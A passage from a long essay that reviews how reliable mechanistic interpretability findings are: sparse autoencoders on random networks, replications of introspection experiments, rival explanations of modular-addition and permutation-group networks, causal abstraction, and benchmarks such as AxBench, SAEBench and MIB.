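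The likely explanation is that even a random network passes along some information about which word it has received, so an SAE can find an item that fires for one particular word, which makes the item very easy to label. To check this, the team used entropy to measure how widely each item's activation was spread over different words. An item that fires only for "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally for four words has 2 bits. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models, as we would expect if the features there were more abstract, but tended to stay low in the random models.

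In the revised version of the paper, Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't by themselves show that an SAE has recovered what a network learned to compute. They say some features in trained models clearly do come from learning. They also allow that the SAEs may be describing the random networks correctly, since preserving information about words is a kind of computation. They don't treat entropy as a direct measure of abstraction.

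Other comparisons came out better for SAEs. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers found that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one quite well, and Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in their smallest models. In chess-playing networks, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be a special case, because words already correspond to concepts and most words are rare.

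The result does change how earlier successes look. Cunningham's group reported that SAE features scored higher than features from rival methods, and that comparison can stand because all the methods were applied to the same trained network. But many readers probably also concluded from a high score that the features are the ones the network learned to use, and that conclusion no longer follows.

### Explanations as estimates

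As a general remedy, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty and testing it against alternatives. In a small example of what happens otherwise, the paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights and looks for activity related to whether each review is positive. Many patterns of activity pass the usual 5% significance test, and a probe trained on the activations does better than chance.

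Correcting for the number of tests would remove the isolated patterns but not the probe's success, because even a random network presumably produces different activations for "terrible" and "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. That success doesn't show that the network computes sentiment. Testing that claim requires comparing the probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on random copies, rather than with chance. If a probe scores 85% on a trained network and between 78% and 82% on 20 random copies, its score on the trained network is 35 points above chance but only about five points above its scores on networks that have learned nothing. When the paper applies a test of this kind to probing, some findings disappear and the remaining effects become substantially smaller.

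The paper separates several ways for an explanation to go wrong, and they call for different responses:

- *Estimation error.* The answer changes with the seed, the data or the settings. Researchers can measure this by repeating the analysis.
- *Misspecification.* Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as might happen if features are not directions at all.
- *Claim mismatch.* The experiment measures one thing and the paper claims another, like the probe for sentiment.
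- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so that more data of the same sort would not help.

The paper treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, which makes the explanation something researchers can estimate. Under this approach, researchers should state in advance which questions the stand-in has to answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the questions might be what the model would output if someone changed a given attention head. The permitted forms would be small sets of components, and the error would be the difference between the circuit's logits and the full model's. Two teams that had written this down would at least know whether they disagreed about the network or had asked different questions.

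I expect this to help most in disputes where each side has chosen its own measure without saying so. It won't do much about a biased method, because a biased method can still have very small error bars. The paper concedes that outperforming a completely random network is a weak test. It suggests harder comparisons, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a copy from partway through training. A feature can be absent from the random network but already present after a tenth of training, which raises a new question even though the feature passed the first test.

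### Other teams, other models

Repetition by a different group with its own code is a stronger check, since that group is less likely to repeat the first group's mistakes. One of the larger joint efforts concerns attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another, and eventually the output, on a single prompt. Anthropic introduced these graphs for its own models. In August 2025, researchers from several organisations, including Anthropic, published a shared report on their work with the method, some of it on open models. The report is good evidence that people outside Anthropic can use the technique, but weaker evidence that any particular graph Anthropic published about Claude is correct.

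Another example, from 2026, is the "J-space", a set of directions that Anthropic identified with the words a model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, and their responses appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda's contribution includes an independent replication on an open model. It is encouraging that a researcher at a rival company could do this so quickly, although he replicated only some of the findings.

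Some people have also started to replicate research for its own sake. Zephaniah Roe describes the Second Look Fellowship, a summer programme at the University of Chicago in which fellows replicate safety papers that other work depends on. The fellows often found that the code was incomplete or that its settings did not match the paper.

One of the papers they chose was by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. It argues that superposition makes networks easier to fool. An attacker makes a tiny change to the input, and because features share the same few numbers inside the network, the change can push one feature in the direction of another. The fellows rebuilt the experiment with small artificial networks and confirmed all three of its main claims in that setting. But the numbers differed. The table gives the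 percentage of inputs that a network with five internal numbers still classified correctly under attack:

| Features per internal number | Paper | Authors' released code | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 87.2 | 97.0 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 59.0 | 66.4 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 33.5 | 36.7 | 30.1 |

The trend is clear in the replication. In the second row, however, the released code gives a figure that is almost ten points higher than the paper's and runs against the trend. The paper described an attack that starts from several random points, but the code left this out, so its attack was weaker and rerunning it would not have repeated the experiment described. The fellows followed the paper and found better attacks. They also trained their networks for longer, which affects the comparison too.

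### One paper, two outcomes

The most interesting replications are of experiments that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published in 2025 on whether Claude has any awareness of its internal states. Two of his findings have fared quite differently.

In one experiment, Lindsey told the model to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. Lindsey found that the word was more strongly present in the activations when the model had been told to think about it. A student project, *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, found the same effect, though smaller, in one of Google's open models. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, another Second Look replication, found it in 14 open models from three families, with between 0.3 and 235 billion parameters.

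Second Look also used a stricter test. Lindsey had mostly compared the strength of the word's representation with zero. Second Look compared it with the range for unrelated words, and the effect still stood out in every model. However, its results for Google's models were very noisy until it subtracted the average activation, a standard correction for models in which a few huge activations dominate the rest.

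The finding held up, but as in psychology, repeating the effect did not settle what it means. The effect appeared in a model with only 270 million parameters, and the team saw no clear trend with size, so it doubts that the models are reflecting on their own thoughts. An instruction to think about a word may simply mark the following text as something to pay attention to, and Lindsey himself had suggested a similar mechanism.

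In the other experiment, Lindsey added the direction for some concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Sometimes Claude said it did and named the concept. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) points out that these results depended on one specific prompt, spread over several turns of conversation. It varied the format and found the models' self-reports narrow and sensitive to the wording. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* searched different layers and injection strengths in a large open model and found no case that met Lindsey's strict definition. The same post cites an independent replication by Lederman and Mahowald in 2026, in which large open models could detect that something was off but not identify what.

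Whether the injection result replicates therefore depends on whether noticing is enough or the model must also name the concept. It also depends on the model. These teams couldn't inject concepts into Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights, so they were testing whether the finding generalises to other models. A failure in Llama might mean that Lindsey's result was fragile, or that Claude can do something Llama can't. Only someone with access to Claude's weights could repeat the original experiment to find out which.

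## Can rival explanations of one network be decided between?

Repeating an experiment can't decide between two explanations that both predict its result. Interpretability researchers have had this problem even with tiny networks that do arithmetic, where they can check every possible input and already understand the mathematics of the task. Because these networks are so simple, researchers can see fairly clearly what it takes to settle a dispute about how they work.

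### Adding on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network had one layer of attention and one layer of neurons, and they showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. Much later in training, it got nearly all of the rest right, so it must have learned a general method.

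By their account, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. The method is easiest to follow for 9 + 5 on an ordinary clock with 12 numbers:

1. Give each number n an angle of 30n degrees and store the angle's cosine and sine. For 9 the angle is 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. For 5 it is 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

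   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle for 2. Each possible answer then gets a logit equal to the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60°. The right answer, 2, gets 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

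One circle gives the right answer a logit only slightly higher than the next best, so the network uses several circles with the numbers in different orders. On a second circle, each number might be 150° from the one before, which gives 1 and 3 logits of −0.87. Adding the logits from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly used five circles.

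They had several kinds of evidence. A formula built from five such cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five waves made the network perform worse, while removing all the other waves slightly improved its performance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single wave. But as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, they had not explained how the layer of neurons does its part of the calculation.

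### Adding on a pizza

The identities in step 2 require the network to multiply two quantities, which attention can do but ordinary neurons cannot do easily. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention. Others had fixed attention, which treats every input alike, so they had to rely on their neurons.

A ReLU neuron replaces a negative sum with zero. Two such neurons can compute an absolute value, because one outputs x when x is positive and the other outputs −x when x is negative. Zhong and colleagues found that absolute values are enough to add on a circle. They called this method the pizza algorithm and the earlier one the clock algorithm.

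The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. On the 12-number clock, the points for 9 and 5 have their midpoint at (−0.43, −0.25), halfway from the centre to 7. The pairs 8 + 6 and 0 + 2 also give 2, and their midpoints lie on the same line, which runs from 7 through the centre to 1. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the circle into slices. The network still has to turn the direction of the midpoint into the answer by doubling its angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values:

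|−0.43| − |−0.25| = 0.18

(|−0.43 − 0.25| − |−0.43 + 0.25|) / √2 = 0.35

An arrow to the point (0.18, 0.35) has an angle of about 63°, close to the right answer's 60°. The trained networks used a more complicated version of this calculation.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and lies on every line. It is also less reliable for pairs that are nearly opposite. The formulas for the logit of an answer c show the difference, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

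clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

If a network uses the pizza algorithm, its confidence in the right answer, measured by the logit, should depend on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0, where the distance completely determines the logit, to 1, where it has no effect. A network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. The pizza algorithm also implies that a small change to the stored point for a should have the same effect on the output as the same change to b, because the output depends only on the midpoint between them. The two effects were 99% similar with fixed attention and 33% similar with ordinary attention.

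The team then removed all but one circle from the fixed-attention network. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the remaining logits, and the clock formula about 75%. If the clock formula had been tested alone, 75% might have looked like decent support for it.

Each algorithm seemed to be the correct explanation for different networks. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, although some seemed to use both. However, about two thirds of the one-layer networks did not arrange the numbers in circles, and the team left a detailed analysis of those for later.

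### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clock and pizza are two versions of a more general method. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives the conditions for identifying a number from its remainders. On the 12-number clock, 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 is on both lists.

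Networks can't do exactly this modulo 59 or 113, because primes have no smaller divisors to use. But each neuron can respond to a group of answers that lie near one another on one of the circles. The circles put the numbers in different orders, so several together narrow down the answer much as the remainders do. The theory predicts that the number of circles grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so even a much larger modulus should need only a few more. The team found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

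This account doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, because two networks can narrow down the answer in the same way even if one multiplies and the other takes absolute values. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes a much stronger claim, that the clock algorithm "does not occur naturally in practice".

They downloaded one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong's team had released. In each, they examined the sums that all the neurons working with one circle receive before ReLU. In both, these sums formed a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. They then trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of numbers excited each neuron most. The results for fixed and ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable. The comparison could detect differences, because it gave a clearly different result for a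 network that received the two numbers side by side instead of adding their stored points.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of network begin the calculation in much the same way. But Zhong and colleagues had found large differences in how their outputs respond to the inputs. If both networks use the pizza algorithm, something else has to explain those differences. The disagreement is now partly about how different two calculations must be before they count as different algorithms, and more measurements won't settle that unless researchers agree on a definition.

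### Two explanations of one network

Clock and pizza were originally explanations of different networks. In a second dispute, two teams trained networks of the same design on the same task but explained them differently. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, the network had to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in succession. Mathematicians call a system like this a group, and modular addition is another example.

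Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for every finite group and includes the clock algorithm as a special case. It uses a representation, which assigns each member of the group a matrix, or grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two members. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them adds their angles. For rearrangements, one choice is a 5 × 5 grid of 0s and 1s that records which object goes to which place. By their account, the network does the following:

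1. It looks up the matrices for the two rearrangements.
2. It multiplies them to get the matrix of the right answer.
3. It multiplies this by the inverse of each candidate's matrix and adds up the diagonal. The candidate with the largest total wins.

With 5 × 5 matrices, the total is the number of objects the candidate puts in the right place, so the right answer scores 5 and an answer with two objects swapped scores 3. The main network seemed to use 4 × 4 matrices, for which every total is one lower, along with a simpler representation that records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps.

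The evidence looked strong. These two representations accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logits, and removing the rest made no difference to performance. Of the 128 neurons, 119 worked with the 4 × 4 matrices, 7 with the even-or-odd representation, and 2 never fired. The researchers could recover the right answer's matrix from the neurons' activations almost exactly. When they removed the directions that contained the 4 × 4 matrix, the network did worse than random guessing. They found a similar pattern in networks trained on six other groups.

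Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They looked at the numbers each neuron received from each rearrangement and found that most neurons received only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, here a set of rearrangements with something in common, such as all 24 that put object 1 in place 5.

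Suppose a neuron helps to test whether object 1 ends up in place 5 after two rearrangements. The first moves object 1 to some place, and the second moves the object in some place to place 5. Object 1 ends up in place 5 only if these two places are the same. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first rearrangement, depending on whether the place is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. It receives the corresponding number with its sign reversed from the second. If both places are 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron outputs 0. If they are 2 and 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron fires, which rules out place 5 for object 1. ReLU turns negative sums into 0, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

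According to the coset explanation, the network only needs to detect whether a sum is zero, so it should work even better with absolute values in place of ReLU, although it never trained with them. Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 networks, and the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. They also reversed the sign of everything the neurons received from one of the rearrangements, which should stop matching places from cancelling out. Accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to 0%. Reversing the signs for both rearrangements had no effect, again as predicted.

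### Why both explanations looked sound

Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication is also what the coset explanation would predict:

| Finding | Matrix multiplication | Cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Weights match a few representations | Predicted | Predicted |
| Logits follow the diagonal totals | Predicted | Predicted |
| Neurons receive only a few distinct values | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Absolute values work better than ReLU | Not predicted | Predicted |

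Stander and colleagues proved that if a network counts the cosets that a candidate shares with the right answer, the count will follow the diagonal totals. The 5 × 5 grids show why, since each entry records whether a particular object is in a particular place, which is what the coset neurons test. Someone who recovers the right answer's matrix from the activations may therefore be collecting the results of 25 coset tests. So the experiments by Chughtai and colleagues showed fairly well what information the neurons contain, but not that the network got it by multiplying matrices. Stander's team found no sign of such multiplication except in the even-or-odd representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

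The two explanations are still not equivalent. The networks also used other kinds of coset, and there are many more kinds of coset than basic representations. The same kind of coset circuit could match one representation in one training run and a different representation in another. Under the matrix explanation, these would count as two circuits, even though they work in the same way.

The dispute was friendly. Stander's team discussed the work with Bilal Chughtai and thanked Neel Nanda, who had helped develop the matrix explanation, for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) then reconciled the two explanations in a single framework. According to Lan and colleagues, this showed that both were partly correct but could not be compared directly, because the teams had used different experimental methods.

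Wu and colleagues also tested explanations by using them to prove, from the weights, that the network must get at least a certain share of the answers right. This formal bound on accuracy gives a common scale for comparing explanations. The proof should take less work than running all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. *Modular addition without black-boxes* makes a similar criticism of Zhong's team for describing part of a network by listing its behaviour on every input. If an explanation leaves something out, researchers have to assume the worst about it in the proof, so the guaranteed share falls. An explanation that guarantees 90% therefore accounts for more of the network's success than one that guarantees 10%.

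This helps with disputes where each team chose its own tests. But two quite different explanations could both guarantee 90%, so a good bound doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that works.

### Many explanations for one network

A question is identifiable if the available evidence could single out one answer. Many questions about networks may not be identifiable. For example, a network meant to turn on a light when exactly one of two switches is on might have four neurons. Two fire when only the left switch is on, two fire when only the right switch is on, and any one of the four can turn on the light.

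Any circuit that keeps at least one neuron from each pair gives the right output. There are three ways to do this for each pair, so nine circuits work, and four of them have no redundant neurons. Researchers can also describe the algorithm in more than one way. The network might detect "left only" and "right only", or it might check whether the switches match and then reverse the answer, which would fit because all four neurons are inactive when the switches match.

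Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for explanations of tiny networks and, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. If so many explanations fit, finding one circuit that reproduces a behaviour is weak evidence that it is the right one. Most papers on larger networks present only one circuit, so readers can't tell how many others would have fitted as well.

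*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of this problem. Underspecification means the data are too limited to choose between explanations, and it mainly affects methods such as probes. Overdetermination means several parts of the network are each enough to produce the behaviour, like the paired neurons in the example, and it mainly affects methods that remove or replace components. In either case, explanations that fit equally well can make different predictions about new inputs.

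### Causal abstraction

Some researchers hope to avoid this ambiguity by defining more exactly what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. The leading definition, causal abstraction, requires a mapping between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of those parts always has the effect that changing the matching variable would have in the algorithm.

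A researcher might propose that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, on the 12-number clock by first computing s = a + b and then adding c, and that a certain part of one layer stores s. To test this, they run the network on 9, 5 and 1, for which s is 2, and on 3, 4 and 6, for which s is 7. They then copy that part's activations from the second run into the first, which is a form of activation patching. If the proposal is right, the network should now answer 8, the sum of 7 and 1. Researchers repeat the swap with many inputs and report how often the proposed algorithm correctly predicts the network's answer.

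The test's result depends on the mapping. Suppose the layer contains only copies of the three inputs, and the network does all its adding later. A sufficiently flexible mapping could itself add a and b and call the result s. To change s to 7 while a stays at 9, it would change b to 10, because 9 + 10 gives 7 on the clock. The network would then add 9, 10 and 1 and answer 8, as predicted. Every other swap would work too, even though the layer contains no sum. A similar mapping that itself adds b and c would confirm the rival proposal that the network adds those two first.

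Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that the problem is general. If researchers may use any mapping, causal abstraction becomes uninformative, because they can match a network to an algorithm that it doesn't carry out. In their experiments, the method could produce explanations even for random networks.

### Choosing between explanations that fit

The simplest reply is to restrict the mappings. Many researchers would allow only linear ones, which look for a variable along directions in the space of activations. This would rule out the false account of the three-number network if its layer stored each number as a point on a circle, because no weighted sum of their separate cosines and sines gives the cosine of a + b. But a linear mapping would also miss a variable that the network stored in some other way, so the restriction depends on the hypothesis that features are directions. Researchers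 can at least check whether their mapping is too flexible by trying it on random networks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour choosing between explanations by virtues that philosophers have long discussed, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope. For the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula is more accurate than the clock formula because it accounts for about 99% of the variation instead of 75%. Researchers can also use formal bounds to assess two virtues together, by measuring how much accuracy an explanation guarantees and how short the proof is.

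Virtues can conflict. The account based on remainders covers more kinds of network than the pizza formula, but gives less detail about how any one of them calculates. Kuhn observed that scientists who value the same virtues can still disagree, because they apply and weigh them differently. Simplicity is a particularly uncertain guide here, because training rewards a network for good outputs, and nothing guarantees that it produces them in the simplest way. Listing the virtues in advance would still help, since it would stop researchers from choosing a standard after they know which explanation it favours.

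A third option is to accept several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view because it judges explanations by their use for prediction and control. This makes sense when the explanations are compatible. On the 12-number clock, someone can describe the same addition as turning through angles or as narrowing down a list of answers, much as early researchers of electricity could work with either one electrical fluid or two.

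Accepting both explanations makes less sense when they predict different results. Researchers who accepted both matrix multiplication and cosets from the start would have had no reason to try absolute values, one of the most informative experiments. Researchers can also settle some apparent ties by asking a better question. In the network with two switches, removing one neuron at a time changes nothing, which suggests that none of them matters, but removing both neurons in a pair stops the light from responding to one switch on its own. The best explanation is then that each pair contains a spare, which accounts for all four of the smallest circuits.

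Such experiments will be harder to design for language models. Stander and colleagues could test every possible input, had well-developed mathematics for the task, and still found the project "quite challenging". Nobody can run a language model on every possible text, so two explanations may lead to the same predictions for every prompt researchers have tried but different predictions for others. Supporters of rival explanations could help most by agreeing beforehand on a change to the model for which they expect different results.

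## Do benchmarks measure understanding?

With a benchmark, researchers also agree on the task, the data and the scoring before anyone enters a method. Interpretability researchers have built several since 2023. All of them rank methods, but some give high scores to methods that reveal nothing about how the network works.

### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting a concept in a language model's activations and of steering the model towards it. The researchers used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They took their 500 concepts from the labels that the website Neuronpedia lists for Gemma Scope features, so every concept had at least one SAE feature that supposedly represented it.

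For each concept, another language model wrote 144 training texts, half containing the concept, and about 72 harder texts for the detection test. Some of the harder texts used a related word in a different sense, such as a bank that lends money when the concept was river banks. The detection score is the same measure Google DeepMind used for its harmful-prompt detectors, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the model followed ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

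3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model that talks about bridges but ignores the question scores zero.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
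| ReFT-r1, the team's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means is about as simple as such a method can be. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the labelled SAE features on both tests.

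A method can score well on the detection test without looking at the network. The classifier in the last row only counted the words in each text, and it scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical quirks in text written by language models. Prompting got the best score on the steering test, and it doesn't involve looking inside the network either. AxBench therefore measures how well people can control a model, as Wu and colleagues intended, and someone could top its steering table without understanding the model at all.

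The poor steering scores count against the SAE labels. If a feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, we would expect amplifying it to make the model mention the bridge. But a feature can detect a concept even if amplifying it doesn't make the model express that concept. The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering, and using the training texts to choose SAE features greatly improved detection without improving steering.

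### The reply to AxBench

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were at least partly responsible for the SAEs' results, and suggested that better ones might help. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried this on the larger Gemma model. Neuronpedia's labels come from a language model, so they replaced them with topics that people had assigned:

1. Collect posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball".
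2. For every feature and tag, measure how well the feature's activity in a post predicts the tag.
3. Drop tags with too few posts, and features that seem to have little effect on the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag, and use the tag as the feature's label.

With these labels, SAE steering on several forums roughly matched AxBench's reported LoRA score of about 0.6, but prompting still did better. In AxBench, SAEs had scored 0.19 and 0.14 at the two layers of the same model.

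Jørgensen and Hansen also repeated the original test with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels, and got much the same poor result as Wu and colleagues. The new procedure picked features that steered better even under their Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from choosing better features. Using sparser SAEs made little difference. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, and say AxBench had used one strength for all of them. However, Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept.

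The disagreement has narrowed, since both sides now blame the labels for at least part of the SAEs' poor showing and both find that prompting steers better. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested something somewhat different from Wu and colleagues, who chose a concept and measured how well each method could steer towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen started with the whole dictionary and kept the features that best matched some topic, so their result is little help to someone who wants to steer towards a topic that no feature matches well.

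The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting improved on the new topics too, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to work with than many of Neuronpedia's labels. LoRA and difference in means might also have improved, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun them. The claim in the paper's full title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" therefore goes further than its evidence. The team also failed to steer a Llama model well with a different collection of SAEs.

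The scoring also had a weakness. When the team amplified a feature labelled as ornithology and asked for the history of Walt Disney, the model described him as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches. The judge gave the reply 0 for including the concept, despite the bird and the finches, and this made the overall score 0. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial with Danish students and found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another, but such errors add noise to every method's scores.

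The concept rating matters more than the overall score for judging understanding. The SAE features came close to prompting on that rating, which is fairly good evidence that the new labels describe what these features do to the output. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage to the model. They think the damage makes steering less useful in products, but that researchers can still use it to check labels.

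### Many scores for one autoencoder

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect signs of quality. *SAEBench* (2025) collects several such measures, and SAE researchers commonly use it to argue that a new design is better than an old one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the measures themselves. He ran each one five times on a single unchanged SAE, varying only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two scores must be before the difference is probably real:

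| Measure | What earns a high score | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | A few items are enough to recognise a topic | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | The same | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | A language model can predict from an item's label when it will switch on | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Changing items alters one fact the model gives and leaves others alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
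| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting a few items removes a bias from a probe | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting a few items harms one probe and spares the others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last measure, an SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as its rival before a single comparison meant anything.

The last two measures have a worse problem. Chanin saved copies of four SAEs throughout training and scored every copy. On the versions of these measures that delete 500 items, scores fell as training went on, as though training had made the SAEs worse.

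He then compared four variants of one design, as researchers often do when tuning a design, and trained each from three random starts. On nine of the measures and settings he tried, each of the three starts produced a different winner. The rankings also varied widely from one measure to another. Their average agreement was 0.08 for these similar SAEs, compared with 0.44 for a set of very different SAEs, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

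The low figure may be due to noise rather than to the measures capturing different kinds of quality. If four SAEs are almost equally good, noise will scramble any ranking of them, even when two measures capture the same thing. Either way, researchers can infer almost nothing about the other measures from a small improvement on one.

Chanin's audit also examined whether steady scores are valid. Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure, but in the tests on artificial data described earlier, SAEs could reconstruct well while missing most of the true features. So Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and checked which measures tracked how well the SAEs recovered those features. One measure, spurious correlation removal, gave better SAEs lower scores when it deleted many items. RAVEL and automated interpretation need real language, so he could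 not test them this way.

He concluded that sparse probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable measure, and that people should stop using the last two measures in the table to evaluate SAEs. Some researchers already report results more carefully. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) gives probing scores on the 113 datasets and RAVEL scores, each with its average and spread over five training runs. One accuracy, for example, is 0.765 ± 0.004. Readers can use the spread to judge whether a competing method's 0.770 would be a meaningful improvement.

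### Finding circuits and variables

AxBench and SAEBench mostly score what people can do with a direction or a dictionary. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) comes closer to scoring explanations. It covers four tasks and five models, and has two tracks.

The circuit track tests how well a method finds the components and connections that matter most for a task. Entrants submit circuits of several sizes, or an importance score for every component. The organisers plot how closely each circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour against the circuit's size, and use the area under the curve as the score. A method that recovers most of the behaviour with 5% of the connections will therefore usually beat one that needs 40%.

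In the other track, a method has to locate a variable the model uses, such as a running total, and the organisers check its answer with the swapping test from causal abstraction.

Methods that estimate the effect of each patch from gradients and methods that learn which components to switch off did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction from examples of what should happen after a swap, did best at finding variables. SAE features did no better than single neurons.

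That comparison is fair for someone who already knows which variable to look for. Distributed alignment search needs a person to specify the variable and the correct answer after each swap, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without either. A benchmark that specifies the variable in advance can't measure whether a method would have discovered it.

A competition at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects were unstable. This is encouraging because unstable circuits were a known weakness in the field, and entrants could raise their public scores by reducing that instability.

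In the variable track, methods that used non-linear functions made substantial gains. These gains are harder to interpret because of the problem Sutter and colleagues identified with flexible mappings. The winning entries may have found variables that the model stores in a complicated way, or their mappings may have done some of the computation themselves. Running the same methods on random networks would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

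### Networks with known answers

The most direct way to score an explanation is to compare it with the truth. Protein researchers could do this in their CASP contest because experimenters had already determined the structures. Interpretability researchers have tried to make the same comparison possible by building networks whose algorithm they know.

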